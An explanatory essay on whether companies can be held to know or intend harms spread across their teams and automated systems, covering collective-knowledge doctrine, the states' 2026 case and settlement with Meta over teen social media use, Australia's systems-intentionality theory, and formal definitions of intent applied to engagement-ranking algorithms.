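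Other plaintiffs have since made similar accusations. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI and wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued the company on October 14, 2026. San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines filed their case, had 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families there as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

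## The case that a company can know what no single employee knows

To prove recklessness, a plaintiff has to find somebody who was aware of the risk. In a large company there may be no such person, because the employees who hold the relevant facts never compare them.

Take an invented company with three teams:

- The ranking team raised the weight on comments from 1 to 5 in version 12 of the feed, which it released to everybody in March.
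- The testing team had compared version 12 with version 11 on live users. It found that the new version would push another 100,000 teenagers past three hours a day on the app, and recorded this as a success. The team tests dozens of versions a month and doesn't know what changed in each.
- The survey team found that 12% of teenagers who spend more than three hours a day on the app are severely distressed, against 4% of other teenagers. It doesn't know why some of them spend so long there.

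Anyone with all three results could do a short calculation:

100,000 × (12% − 4%) = 8,000 more severely distressed teenagers.

The figure is right only if the extra time causes the distress, and it may not, since unhappy teenagers might use the app more. But most people would want to check a risk of 8,000 possible injuries, and the ranking team could remove it by setting the weight back to 1. Nobody does the calculation, and one of the 100,000 becomes ill and sues.

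Under respondeat superior, a court considers the employees one at a time. The ranking engineer knows about a weight, the tester about viewing time and the survey researcher about unhappy teenagers. None of them is aware that version 12 might be hurting anyone, so no employee has a reckless or knowing state of mind for the court to attribute to the company. The plaintiff may still win compensation for negligence by showing that a careful company would have compared the survey with the test results. But she has little hope of punitive damages, even before the court applies California's managing-agent rule.

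Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, the court treats the company as knowing everything its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so the company knows all three facts. Most of the argument about the doctrine is about the harder question of whether the company also knows what follows from those facts.

### The bank and its tellers

The doctrine has roots in trucking cases. In *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.* (1974), a federal judge in Virginia found that a trucking company had wilfully disregarded safety regulations, because its employees collectively knew about the violations and the company did nothing. The judge wrote that a company can't plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had all the information and understood what it meant.

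The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by cashing several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. At the bank's trial for wilfully breaking the reporting law, the judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" within the scope of their jobs. Under this instruction, if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all three parts.

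On appeal, the bank objected that this made it a criminal for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network", as Elliott recounts in the University of Chicago Law Review essay *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge into small components, so the sum of those components is the company's knowledge of an operation. Otherwise a bank could avoid the reporting law by dividing its work finely enough.

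The conviction may not have needed the collective knowledge doctrine. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, point out that the offence required wilfulness, and that the appeals court looked to one person, the head teller, for evidence of it. The head teller had received a memo about which transactions the bank had to report, and once chose not to file a report because the man was "a good customer". Elliott describes the customer as spreading each withdrawal over different tellers, but in the appeals court's account he handed the cheques to a single teller, who would have known the total without combining information from colleagues.

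Commentators disagree about how many courts have adopted the doctrine. Elliott writes that most federal appeals courts have, while Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, writes that few courts have. The disagreement may come partly from whether they count courts that only mention the doctrine with approval. Courts whose decisions depend on it are rare by any count.

### Limits in contracting and securities cases

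The most important decision against the doctrine is *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (*SAIC*, 2010). The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it also had dealings with businesses that stood to gain from the Commission's decisions. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover triple damages from contractors who knowingly make false claims for payment. The trial judge let the jury combine what different employees knew. The federal appeals court in Washington set aside the verdict under the Act because the judge's instruction allowed the government to win by proving "a type of loose constructive knowledge", meaning knowledge the law attributes to a person whether or not they have it.

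After *SAIC*, a plaintiff can still prove that a company acted knowingly without combining what different employees knew. The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A court can therefore find that a company was deliberately ignorant or reckless if it organized itself so that the people signing its certificates never heard about conflicts.

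Securities fraud requires *scienter*, an intention to deceive investors or, in most courts, recklessness about the truth. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a federal appeals court held that courts should look at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statement, not of the workforce as a whole. Judge Richard Posner was more flexible in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008). He imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors could show scienter without naming an official, because somebody who knew the truth must have approved such a dramatic announcement. But Posner was still inferring that at least one person was guilty, whereas under a theory of collective knowledge a company can be guilty even if every employee is innocent.

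Suppose an executive of the invented company who has never seen the survey tells investors that its feed is good for teenagers. Under *Southland*, the survey team's knowledge doesn't make the executive's statement fraudulent. Posner's reasoning doesn't help much either, because an uninformed executive might approve such a vague reassurance.

### Why intent is harder to add up

Courts that combine what different employees know and attribute it to the company usually refuse to do the same with intent. In *First Equity v. Standard & Poor's* (1988), a federal judge in New York accepted that a company may be treated as knowing what its employees collectively know, but not that it can have a guilty state of mind that no employee has. A Pennsylvania judge made the same distinction in *United States v. LBS Bank* (1990).

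The distinction makes sense. A fact stays the same when one person passes it to another. The survey team could have emailed its result to the ranking team, and a court applying collective knowledge in effect treats the company as if it had. Intentions don't combine this way. The ranking engineers want comments, the testers want longer sessions, and the survey researchers want to know how teenagers feel. Nobody wants teenagers to be distressed, and combining these aims doesn't create that intention. To find a purpose, the court would have to guess what the employees would have done with all three results, and they might well have put the weight back to 1.

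Nyquist and colleagues also argue that it would be unfair to let prosecutors establish a company's intent by combining the states of mind of innocent employees, because it would then be easier to convict a company of an offence of intent than to convict a person.

The prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) came closest to combining what individual employees innocently knew into a guilty state of mind for the company. One of PG&E's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. Prosecutors told a grand jury that it could charge the company with knowingly and wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules based on the actions of all its employees. A federal judge refused to throw out the charges, reasoning that the prosecutors had not asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information, and that employees who knew of a legal duty and disregarded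 it could together show a wilful violation.

Nyquist and colleagues report that the judge at PG&E's trial told the jury the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the view of a commentator, quoted by Diamantis, who called this the first decided case in decades to hold a company liable on a theory of collective intent.

In the trucking, banking and pipeline cases, the law had also given each company a specific duty, such as reporting large cash transactions, and employees knew about it. No regulation required the invented company to compare its survey with its test results.

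### Federal prosecutors step back

The US Justice Department has moved away from the doctrine. At a foreign bribery conference in December 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche and Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual whose conduct counts as the company's. Galeotti allowed for exceptions but said the Department did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge spread across an organization. He had made a similar point in June 2025, when new foreign bribery guidelines instructed prosecutors not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures".

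Under this policy, federal prosecutors are very unlikely to charge the invented company, because they have no individual to charge. But the policy doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who have brought most of the cases over social media.

Nyquist and colleagues at the law firm Covington & Burling, writing from the defence side, welcome the change but advise companies not to relax, because a later administration could reverse the policy in time to prosecute conduct from this one. They also warn that prosecutors may see information silos as deliberate. A prosecutor who can prove that the silos were deliberate doesn't need to rely on collective knowledge.

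### Which conclusions a company has drawn

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks courts and scholars have confused two versions of collective knowledge. He imagines a customer who withdraws $5,500 from each of two branches of a bank. Each teller knows about one withdrawal, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. If the bank knows only what its employees know, it knows these three facts but not that a report is due. Somebody still has to notice that the same person made both withdrawals, add the amounts and compare the total with the $10,000 limit.

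In *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019), Diamantis makes the same point with an example about loose change. A person who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to say whether the total reaches five dollars, but doesn't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94.

The version of the doctrine that only collects facts is therefore nearly useless to a plaintiff. The version that courts apply also attributes conclusions to the company, with no obvious limit on which ones. Any large set of facts has endless implications, and a company that "knew" them all would know things its best analysts could never have worked out. For the invented company, the figure of 8,000 takes one line of arithmetic, but finding out whether time on the app causes distress might take a year-long experiment. A court could reasonably attribute the figure to the company but not the result of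 an experiment that nobody ran. The company would then know of a risk, which is enough for recklessness at most.

Diamantis's essay proposes two variables for deciding which conclusions to attribute to a company. The first is how much it would have cost the company to build and run a system that collected the facts, drew the conclusion and put an employee in a position to know it. The second is how common such systems are among similar companies.

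Suppose the invented company could have done this by paying one analyst $150,000 a year to read the surveys against the test results, which is cheap for a company with millions of users. If eight of its ten closest rivals employ such an analyst, a court should treat the company as knowing of the risk. If none of them do, the low cost still favors treating the company as knowing, but the rivals' practice weighs against it, and the answer depends on how much weight the court gives to each. Relying heavily on what rivals do would let an industry set its own standard, which Judge Learned Hand refused to allow in a case about tugboats without radios.

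The 2019 article's version may handle that problem better. It proposes a sliding test with two factors: "effort", which is again the burden of managing the information, and "obviousness", which concerns how other, similar companies would perform with the same information. Even if no rival employs an analyst to combine such results, a rival that had all three might see the danger immediately. But nobody can observe what a rival would have concluded from data it never had, so each side would hire an expert to testify on that question.

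Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher at the University of Surrey, proposes a much narrower rule for Britain. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made it easier to convict companies of economic crimes, but Sarch thinks gaps remain. According to AlphaGalileo's *Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes*, he would let courts add up employees' knowledge only where senior managers deliberately interfered with the flow of information to escape liability. In his example, a company sends a regulator a false report. Several employees each know part of what would expose it, but managers have kept them from sharing what they know.

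Nobody interfered at the invented company, so under Sarch's rule it doesn't know of the risk. Suppose instead that the head of product guesses what the survey will show and forbids the researchers to send it to the engineers. Sarch would then add together what the two teams know. An American plaintiff might not need his rule, because the head of product seems wilfully blind and respondeat superior would attribute her state of mind to the company. The rule would matter more if she had separated the teams years earlier as a general precaution, because she would then have had no belief about this particular risk, and American law requires such a belief for wilful blindness.

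The approaches give these answers to whether the invented company knows of the risk:

| Approach | Nobody happens to join the facts | A manager blocks the survey | Most rivals join such facts cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | No | Only if the manager was aware of the risk or wilfully blind | No |
| Collective knowledge, facts only | No | No, unless the manager was aware or wilfully blind | No |
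| Collective knowledge, every conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamantis | Depends on cost and on rivals | Depends on cost and on rivals | Yes |
| Sarch | No | Yes, if she did it to escape liability | No |

### Negligence under another name

The bank's complaint about its "poor communications network" remains the main objection to collective knowledge. In Elliott's example, an employee of a firm that prepares tax returns unknowingly submits false figures while a colleague who knows they are false is off sick. If a court adds their knowledge together, it treats the firm as having knowingly filed a false return, although the firm was at worst badly organized.

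The same objection applies to Diamantis's compromise. A court deciding whether someone was negligent also looks at what a precaution would have cost and whether others in the business take it. A company that fails his test has been careless with information, and treating that carelessness as knowledge exposes the company to punishments that legislatures reserved for worse conduct.

Diamantis wants to limit this danger, but he thinks current law also has the opposite fault. Companies can spread information so thinly that nobody "knows" anything, and then they can't be convicted of an offence that requires knowledge. He is right that this is a serious gap, though a legislature could also close it by writing an offence that requires only negligence. The teenager in the invented case can already sue for negligence. For her, collective knowledge would mostly make it possible to punish the company,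 and the case for requiring real awareness is strongest when the law punishes.

The objection has less force against Sarch, because a manager who blocks information to escape the law has done something wrong beyond carelessness. In a 1997 article, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein similarly argued that *Bank of New England* and the cases before it had always depended on wilful blindness. Elliott finds this contradictory, since a company can't both know a fact through its employees and avoid knowing it. The contradiction mostly goes away if the person avoiding the fact isn't one of the employees who know it.

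Elliott's own solution comes from management cybernetics, the study of how organizations regulate themselves. He compares a company's internal controls to a thermostat, which reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold" and discards the rest. Under his test, a court should add up employees' knowledge when the company's controls discard information that the law required it to act on. This would excuse the tax firm if its normal procedures would have caught the error. The invented company would be harder to excuse, because its release process measures comments and viewing time but not distress, so it would have approved version 12 whatever the survey found. The test works best when a statute specifies what a company must track, as the reporting law did for banks. Where no statute does, Elliott would have courts look at the practices of other firms, the scale of what went wrong and how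 easily the company could have changed its controls, so they would again be asking much of what they ask in negligence cases.

### The states' federal case against Meta

In the federal case that state attorneys general brought against Meta in 2023, the facts had spread beyond individual teams. By mid-2026, 29 states were suing in Oakland, California. They accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram, designing features that harmed young users, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, in violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

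Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already applied Section 230 to limit the design claims to three kinds of feature: filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for restricting time on the platform, and Instagram's option to hold multiple accounts. The states therefore couldn't argue that ranking posts for engagement was itself an unfair practice.

The claims about misleading statements made the engagement objective relevant to the case again. In 2021, a senator asked Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, whether the company's business model was to have "more eyeballs" on its services for longer. She replied that this was "not actually how we build our products". To decide whether her answer was misleading, jurors would have to consider what Meta built its products to do.

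Meta asked the judge to rule for it without a trial, and she refused on June 29, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge deciding such a motion must read the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial. The messages she cited are therefore evidence that a jury could have accepted, not findings about what Meta knew:

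- One employee wrote: "I worry that driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive."
- Another document said that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to promote engagement.
- A 2019 presentation on teenagers' well-being reported that addiction was common on Instagram and that older teenage girls were the most likely to experience it.
- A 2023 presentation reported that 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram.
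- A document about adolescent biology said that teenagers are sensitive to the pleasant effects of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, and added: "This presents opportunities for us."

The 2023 presentation helps both sides. It shows that Meta had measured the problem, but also that Meta was losing users because of compulsive use, which supports its claim that it did not want to cause such use. The remark about dopamine is more damaging, because the writer treats a weakness of teenagers as something to use. None of these messages shows by itself that the people speaking for Meta had read it.

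### What Meta's speakers knew

Meta made that point in its defence. It argued that the laws of 13 of the states required some form of knowledge, and that its speakers had not known their statements were false. First, it said, addiction to social media was not an established condition, so nobody could know that denying it was false. Second, even if some employees believed the products were addictive, the court could not attribute their belief to the executives who spoke. Meta relied on *JTS Choice Enterprises v. DuPont* (2014), in which a federal court in Colorado held that a plaintiff can't prove fraud by comparing a statement with everything the company is taken to know.

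Gonzalez Rogers left the dispute over addiction to the jury. Two standard diagnostic manuals don't list social media addiction, but she didn't think this settled the dispute, because people speaking for Meta had denied in general terms that its products were addictive. Jurors could take those denials to mean that Meta had not designed its platforms to make teenagers use them compulsively.

On attribution, she found evidence that Mark Zuckerberg, Davis and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "may have had individualized knowledge". Zuckerberg had received two emails in 2019 about research on problematic use, and Mosseri was copied on at least one. Davis had written about problems "such as around addiction". An employee had written "IG is a drug" and complained that Mosseri "freaked out when I talked about dopamine". When a lawyer asked Zuckerberg at his deposition whether Meta knew that problematic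 use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, he answered "Yes".

Zuckerberg's answer is an unusually clear statement of what a company knew, but it covers only the existence of the problem. He accepted that many users had "problematic use", which Meta's researchers used to mean that people felt unable to control their use and thought it was harming their lives, without accepting that Meta's design had caused it. Similarly, the message about Mosseri shows that someone had told him about dopamine, but not that he believed it. He may have meant it when he told Congress "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive".

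The judge didn't have to decide whether a court may add up knowledge from across Meta, because she had evidence about the speakers themselves. But the question might have come up at trial over a 2018 statement, in which Meta told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. The order names no individual speaker for this statement, and the emails to Zuckerberg that have dates are from a year later. If whoever approved the statement had seen nothing to contradict it, the states might have had to rely on what other employees knew.

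The judge was less careful to identify individuals when she considered the intent that some states require for civil penalties. She wrote that the states had enough evidence of "scienter by Meta to meet the highest standard set by state law". Her new example was the document about dopamine, and she didn't say who had written or read it. But she also referred back to her discussion of the speakers, so the passage only weakly supports collective intent.

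### Accounts that Meta did not connect

The dispute about children under 13 is closer to the invented case. COPPA applies to a service aimed at a general audience only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data. Meta disables an account when it has evidence that the user is under 13. It also has data linking accounts that users have connected or that software predicts belong to the same person. Meta could have combined the two to look for other accounts held by a child whose account it had already disabled, but the states alleged that it chose not to.

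According to an internal memo from 2020, Meta had "deprioritized" enforcement against underage users because knowing about them put its COPPA compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing". Using predicted links for advertising but not for checking ages was difficult to defend, according to another comment in the same record.

That comment would matter a great deal under Diamantis's test. The invented company would have had to hire an analyst, but Meta had already built the links and was using them to sell advertising. Applying them to children's accounts might therefore have cost little extra. The states didn't need his test because they argued wilful blindness, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as equivalent to actual knowledge.

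Meta answered that linked accounts often belong to different people, such as a parent and a teenager, and that its predictions were unreliable for individual users. It replied similarly about people who changed their date of birth to show an age under 13. An employee had reported that 70% of those accounts seemed to be involved in fraud, with the owners trying to get them deleted. The judge noted that Meta did not claim this of all the accounts. If the other 30% belonged to children, Meta could be certain that it held many children's data without being certain about any one account. She left all of these questions for trial.

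### The settlement

The trial began on August 18, 2026, with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the four states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties and changes to the platforms. Meta settled in the second week. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on August 26, the day the parties filed it, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not New Mexico, which had already won its own judgment.

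The $17 billion is a maximum. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Calvert explains that the rest depends on Google and TikTok adopting similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks, and paying about $5.3 billion each. Some reports put the total at $18 billion because they include a separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

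The terms for users under 18 appear in the California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). They include:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours;
- no display of the number of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
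- an option to use a feed that is not personalized.

Only the last of these directly concerns ranking. Calvert describes the alternative feed as chronological, so a teenager who chooses it would not have posts ranked by the weighted score. That goes further than the New Mexico judge, who refused to order any change to the algorithm. But the teenager has to choose it, and the announced terms don't restrict what the ordinary feed may optimize for. In two hours of a teenager's day, that feed can still show whatever produces the most comments. EPIC, a privacy group, responded in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more was needed to address the underlying data practices.

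The California announcement mentions no admission of fault. The jury never reached a verdict, and the judge could approve the deal without deciding whether the allegations were true. Plaintiffs in the thousands of continuing private and school-district suits can use the internal documents now on the public record, but they can't cite the settlement as proof that Meta knew it was harming children.

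The settlement may still change what Meta knows. It requires regular reports and an independent auditor with broad access to the company's information and a right to take concerns to the attorneys general. If an auditor at the invented company had sent the survey and the test results together to the head of product, the teenager's lawyers could have pointed to one person who knew of the risk and would not have needed a theory of collective knowledge.

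## The case for reading a company's intent from the system it built

A court that combines what employees know still has no way to combine their intentions. Some legal scholars think it should look for the company's intention in the processes that managers set up and kept running. At the invented company with three teams, that would be the release process, which rewards comments and viewing time but does not account for distress.

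This idea has gone furthest in Australia, in a case about how a college enrolled its students.

### The college that removed its safeguards

Captain Cook College sold online vocational courses. Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid the college, and the student then owed the government the fee plus 20%. The debt arose at a deadline partway through each unit, so a student who withdrew by then owed nothing. Agents recruited more than 90% of the students and earned a fifth of the fee for each one who stayed past the deadline. This gave them a financial incentive to sign up people who didn't understand the debt or couldn't do the course.

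The college had two safeguards against this. Staff phoned new students, without the agent, to check that they understood the cost and could do the course. Staff also withdrew students who took no part in the first weeks and didn't answer calls. About half of students left before the deadline. In September 2015, with enrolments falling and agents unhappy, the college dropped both safeguards. Revenue rose from A$326,125 in August to A$18.9 million in December. Of the roughly 6,000 students who enrolled in those months and stayed past the deadline, 86.5% never opened the online learning system.

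The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national consumer regulator, sued the college for unconscionable conduct. The college answered that it had not intended its agents to mislead anybody, and that the loan scheme had created the risk. Meta has defended itself on similar grounds.

The High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the college's final appeal in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. Two of the judges gave reasons that could apply to almost any company. Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and that systems exist to achieve ends. The college's changes could reverse the fall in revenue only by letting through students whom the safeguards would have stopped. She inferred that the college meant this to happen.

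Justice James Edelman reasoned that to intend something is to choose it as an end or as a means, whether or not one likes it. Someone who flies from London to Manchester to escape a pursuer intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. The college had chosen unsuitable enrolments as its means to profit. The regulator didn't have to identify an individual who had made that choice, because the college's system relied on those enrolments.

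The evidence against the college was unusually strong. Before making the change, managers had seen an audit of a partner's online campus, which didn't withdraw inactive students. About 85% of its students who stayed past the deadline had never logged in, so managers had something like the result of an A/B test. The statute also doesn't make intention an element of unconscionable conduct, so the court could probably have ruled against the college based on what the college knew and gained.

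### Systems intentionality

Both judges cited Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, who calls her theory *systems intentionality*. A company has no brain, so it can act purposefully only through its policies, practices and processes. Bant (2025) argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that the systems a company adopts and operates therefore both reveal and embody its intention.

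She distinguishes general from specific intention. A company that runs a system generally intends the conduct that makes up the system, much as Judge Rennie treated Meta's alleged design choices as deliberate in the insurance case. Whether it also specifically intends a result, such as compulsive use, depends on that system's features.

Bant gives the example of a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. A broken food processor might explain one failure, but the cook has to prove it. If the cook keeps producing pancakes and never changes the method, the obvious conclusion is that the cook means to make them. Bant would similarly make a company prove that a harmful result was a mistake. She would also treat as evidence of its intent the steps it left out and its failure to correct the system later.

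On this view, the engineer's comment weight of 5 is weak evidence of intent on the day of release. It becomes stronger a year later if insults still fill the feed and the release process still doesn't require anyone to read the posts. Facebook's decision to weaken its "bad for the world" model is stronger evidence still, because the company had already tested the version that worked better.

Bant also presumes that a company knows the critical features that make its system work. This fits the college better than a company that uses a trained model. A college manager could have explained in a sentence what the phone call was for, but an engineer who knows the model's formula and weights may not know that insults lead it to predict comments.

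Australian judges have been receptive to the theory. One cited it in March 2024, in a case about a company's duty to disclose information, according to the University of Western Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Holista Colltech Ltd* (2024). In *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Cheong counts two more High Court judges as supporting Gordon's reasoning in *Productivity Partners*, though Bant says only that this is arguable. Edelman's version is narrower than Bant's because he refers to systems built with the authority of senior people, while she would include practices that developed without formal approval, such as engineers changing weights on their own.

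Cheong argues that English courts are already moving in the same direction, but relies on negligence cases about whether a parent company owed a duty of care, which are weak support for inferring intention. American courts are not bound by the Australian decision, and the federal judge in *First Equity* refused to find a guilty state of mind that no employee had. An American plaintiff could more safely use the design of a system as evidence of what a particular executive intended.

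### Algorithms as part of the company's mind

Mihailis Diamantis, who proposed the two-factor tests for corporate knowledge, reaches a similar position with a different argument. He explains on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that respondeat superior doesn't apply to an algorithm, because an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state to attribute to the company. If a company replaces a biased loan officer with biased software, nobody there may have the purpose that the law requires. He worries that this encourages companies to automate decisions before the software is safe.

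The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include external aids that a person relies on, such as a notebook. Diamantis applies this idea to companies in *The Extended Corporate Mind*. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes him as saying that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information on their servers and "intend" decisions reached by their automated systems. Under his parity rule, a company that uses an algorithm to do an employee's job should have the same mental state, in law, as a company whose employees behave in the same way.

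This argument builds on *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016), which proposed that jurors infer a company's mental state from its acts and circumstances as a whole, as they do with people. One of its examples is a ferry that capsized after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 passengers. The operator escaped a manslaughter conviction because no individual employee had been grossly negligent, although there was carelessness throughout the company.

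Under the parity rule, a feed's ranker is comparable to thousands of editors employed to choose posts that will draw comments. If the editors noticed after a few weeks that insults drew comments, and chose more of them, a jury could easily find that they put insults in front of users on purpose. A company whose ranker did the same would therefore have that purpose too. The rule would not give it a purpose to injure anyone, because the editors would have none.

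Knowledge is more difficult, because a human editor would recognize abuse on reading it, whereas the ranker only computes probabilities. A court using the parity rule must decide how much the imaginary editors understand, and that decision could settle the case. Diamantis could fairly reply that a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing people who read the posts with software that doesn't. This reply is strongest when software takes over a job people used to do, and weaker for personalized feeds, since no workforce could choose every post for a hundred million users.

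### Measuring what a company could find out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure corporate knowledge by how quickly and reliably a company could establish a fact with the tools it has. Each possible search gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time)

The company counts as knowing the fact if its best available search reaches a threshold that depends on the legal context.

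Suppose the invented company has an AI search tool that could connect the survey with the test results in two hours. The tool finds documents, summarizes them and checks the summary, and each stage goes wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the total error rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The score is 0.69 with a reference time of eight hours and 0.79 with a reference time of 24 hours. If the threshold is 0.75, the company counts as knowing of the risk only with the 24-hour reference time, even though nothing about the company has changed.

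A court would therefore have to measure the resources the search requires and the error rate of each stage, using data resembling the company's own. It would also have to check whether the tool is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Experts could testify about all of this, but choosing the reference time and the threshold would still be a legal judgment.

Perrier then uses the scores to distinguish mental states. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a good enough search, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a reliable search that would have taken few resources, and reckless if it relied on a system that its own tests showed to be unreliable. Another index measures the weighted share of important facts that the company could establish. Perrier tried the method on two invented firms with four questions and 62 documents,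 so its performance on a real company's records is unknown.

The score would be useful in a negligence case, where it matters how easily the company could have found out. It is less useful for proving awareness, since a company can have an excellent search tool without any employee thinking to ask the question.

### Intent in symbols

Bant and Diamantis leave judges and jurors to decide whether a harm was a means to something else. Computer scientists have tried to define "means" precisely enough to test for it in software.

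*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes an early definition of intent by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Under that definition, an agent intends an outcome if it acts to influence whether the outcome happens, the outcome is possible, and no other possible outcome would be better for the agent. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender rewarded for watch time. Users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which earns the recommender the most reward. It can't make anyone fall asleep, but under the earlier definition it intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep.

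The researcher Hal Ashton set out requirements for a definition of intent that would suit algorithms. An agent intends an outcome only if it foresees that its action can cause that outcome, and an agent that intends an end must also intend the steps that lead to it. Ashton distinguished direct intent, which requires the agent to desire the outcome, from indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. These correspond roughly to purpose and knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*.

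Under Ward and colleagues' definition of direct intent, an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. They give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

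In slightly simplified symbols, the main condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as under π in W]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative it could have followed, U is its payoff, and E is the expected value. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which the definition guarantees those outcomes. The left side is the agent's expected payoff from π, and the right side is what its expected payoff from π′ would be if the outcomes in Y happened anyway. The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the inequality, which keeps irrelevant side effects out of Y.

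The two-post ranker scores the insulting post 0.40 and the calm one 0.25. Suppose the insulting post draws more comments because it makes users angry, and that equally angry users would comment on the calm post just as often. If users were going to be angry whichever post they saw, the calm post would score 0.20 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.45. That is more than the insulting post's 0.40, so the ranker intends the anger. A breakdown adds no clicks or comments, so the calm post would still score 0.25 if a user were going to have one whichever post they saw, which means the ranker doesn't intend the breakdown.

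### Cutting the link between harm and engagement

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its payoff. This suggests a practical test of whether a harm is a means or a side effect. An investigator could cut the link between the harm and engagement, so that the harm no longer adds to the score, and see whether the trained system still produces it. If the system stops, the harm was helping it reach its objective. Otherwise, something else was enough to explain its behaviour.

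A hypothetical company uses A/B tests to make two choices. In one test, it compares sending teenagers notifications at midnight with sending them in the afternoon, and counts the sessions that follow. Some of those sessions are compulsive, meaning the teenager was trying to stay off the app. In the other, it compares comment weights of 5 and 1 and counts comments, some of which are bullying.

| Harm | Version | Total | Supplied by the harm | Total after cutting the link |
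|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Midnight notifications | 7,000 sessions | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| Compulsive use | Afternoon notifications | 6,000 sessions | 200 | 5,800 |
| Bullying | Comment weight 5 | 10,000 comments | 300 | 9,700 |
| Bullying | Comment weight 1 | 9,000 comments | 50 | 8,950 |

Midnight notifications beat afternoon ones only because of the compulsive sessions. If the company stops counting those sessions, the afternoon version wins, so compulsive use is a means of raising engagement. The weight of 5 wins with or without the bullying, so the bullying is incidental. That result would change if bullying supplied more than 1,050 of the 10,000 comments. Whether a harm is a means or incidental depends on measurements of the particular system and can't be inferred from the type of harm.

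How much the test helps a plaintiff also depends on which harm she alleges. A teenager who sues over the compulsion itself can argue that the company's system relied on it. The test helps her less if she sues over a sleep disorder that followed, because the disorder itself doesn't lead her to use the product more.

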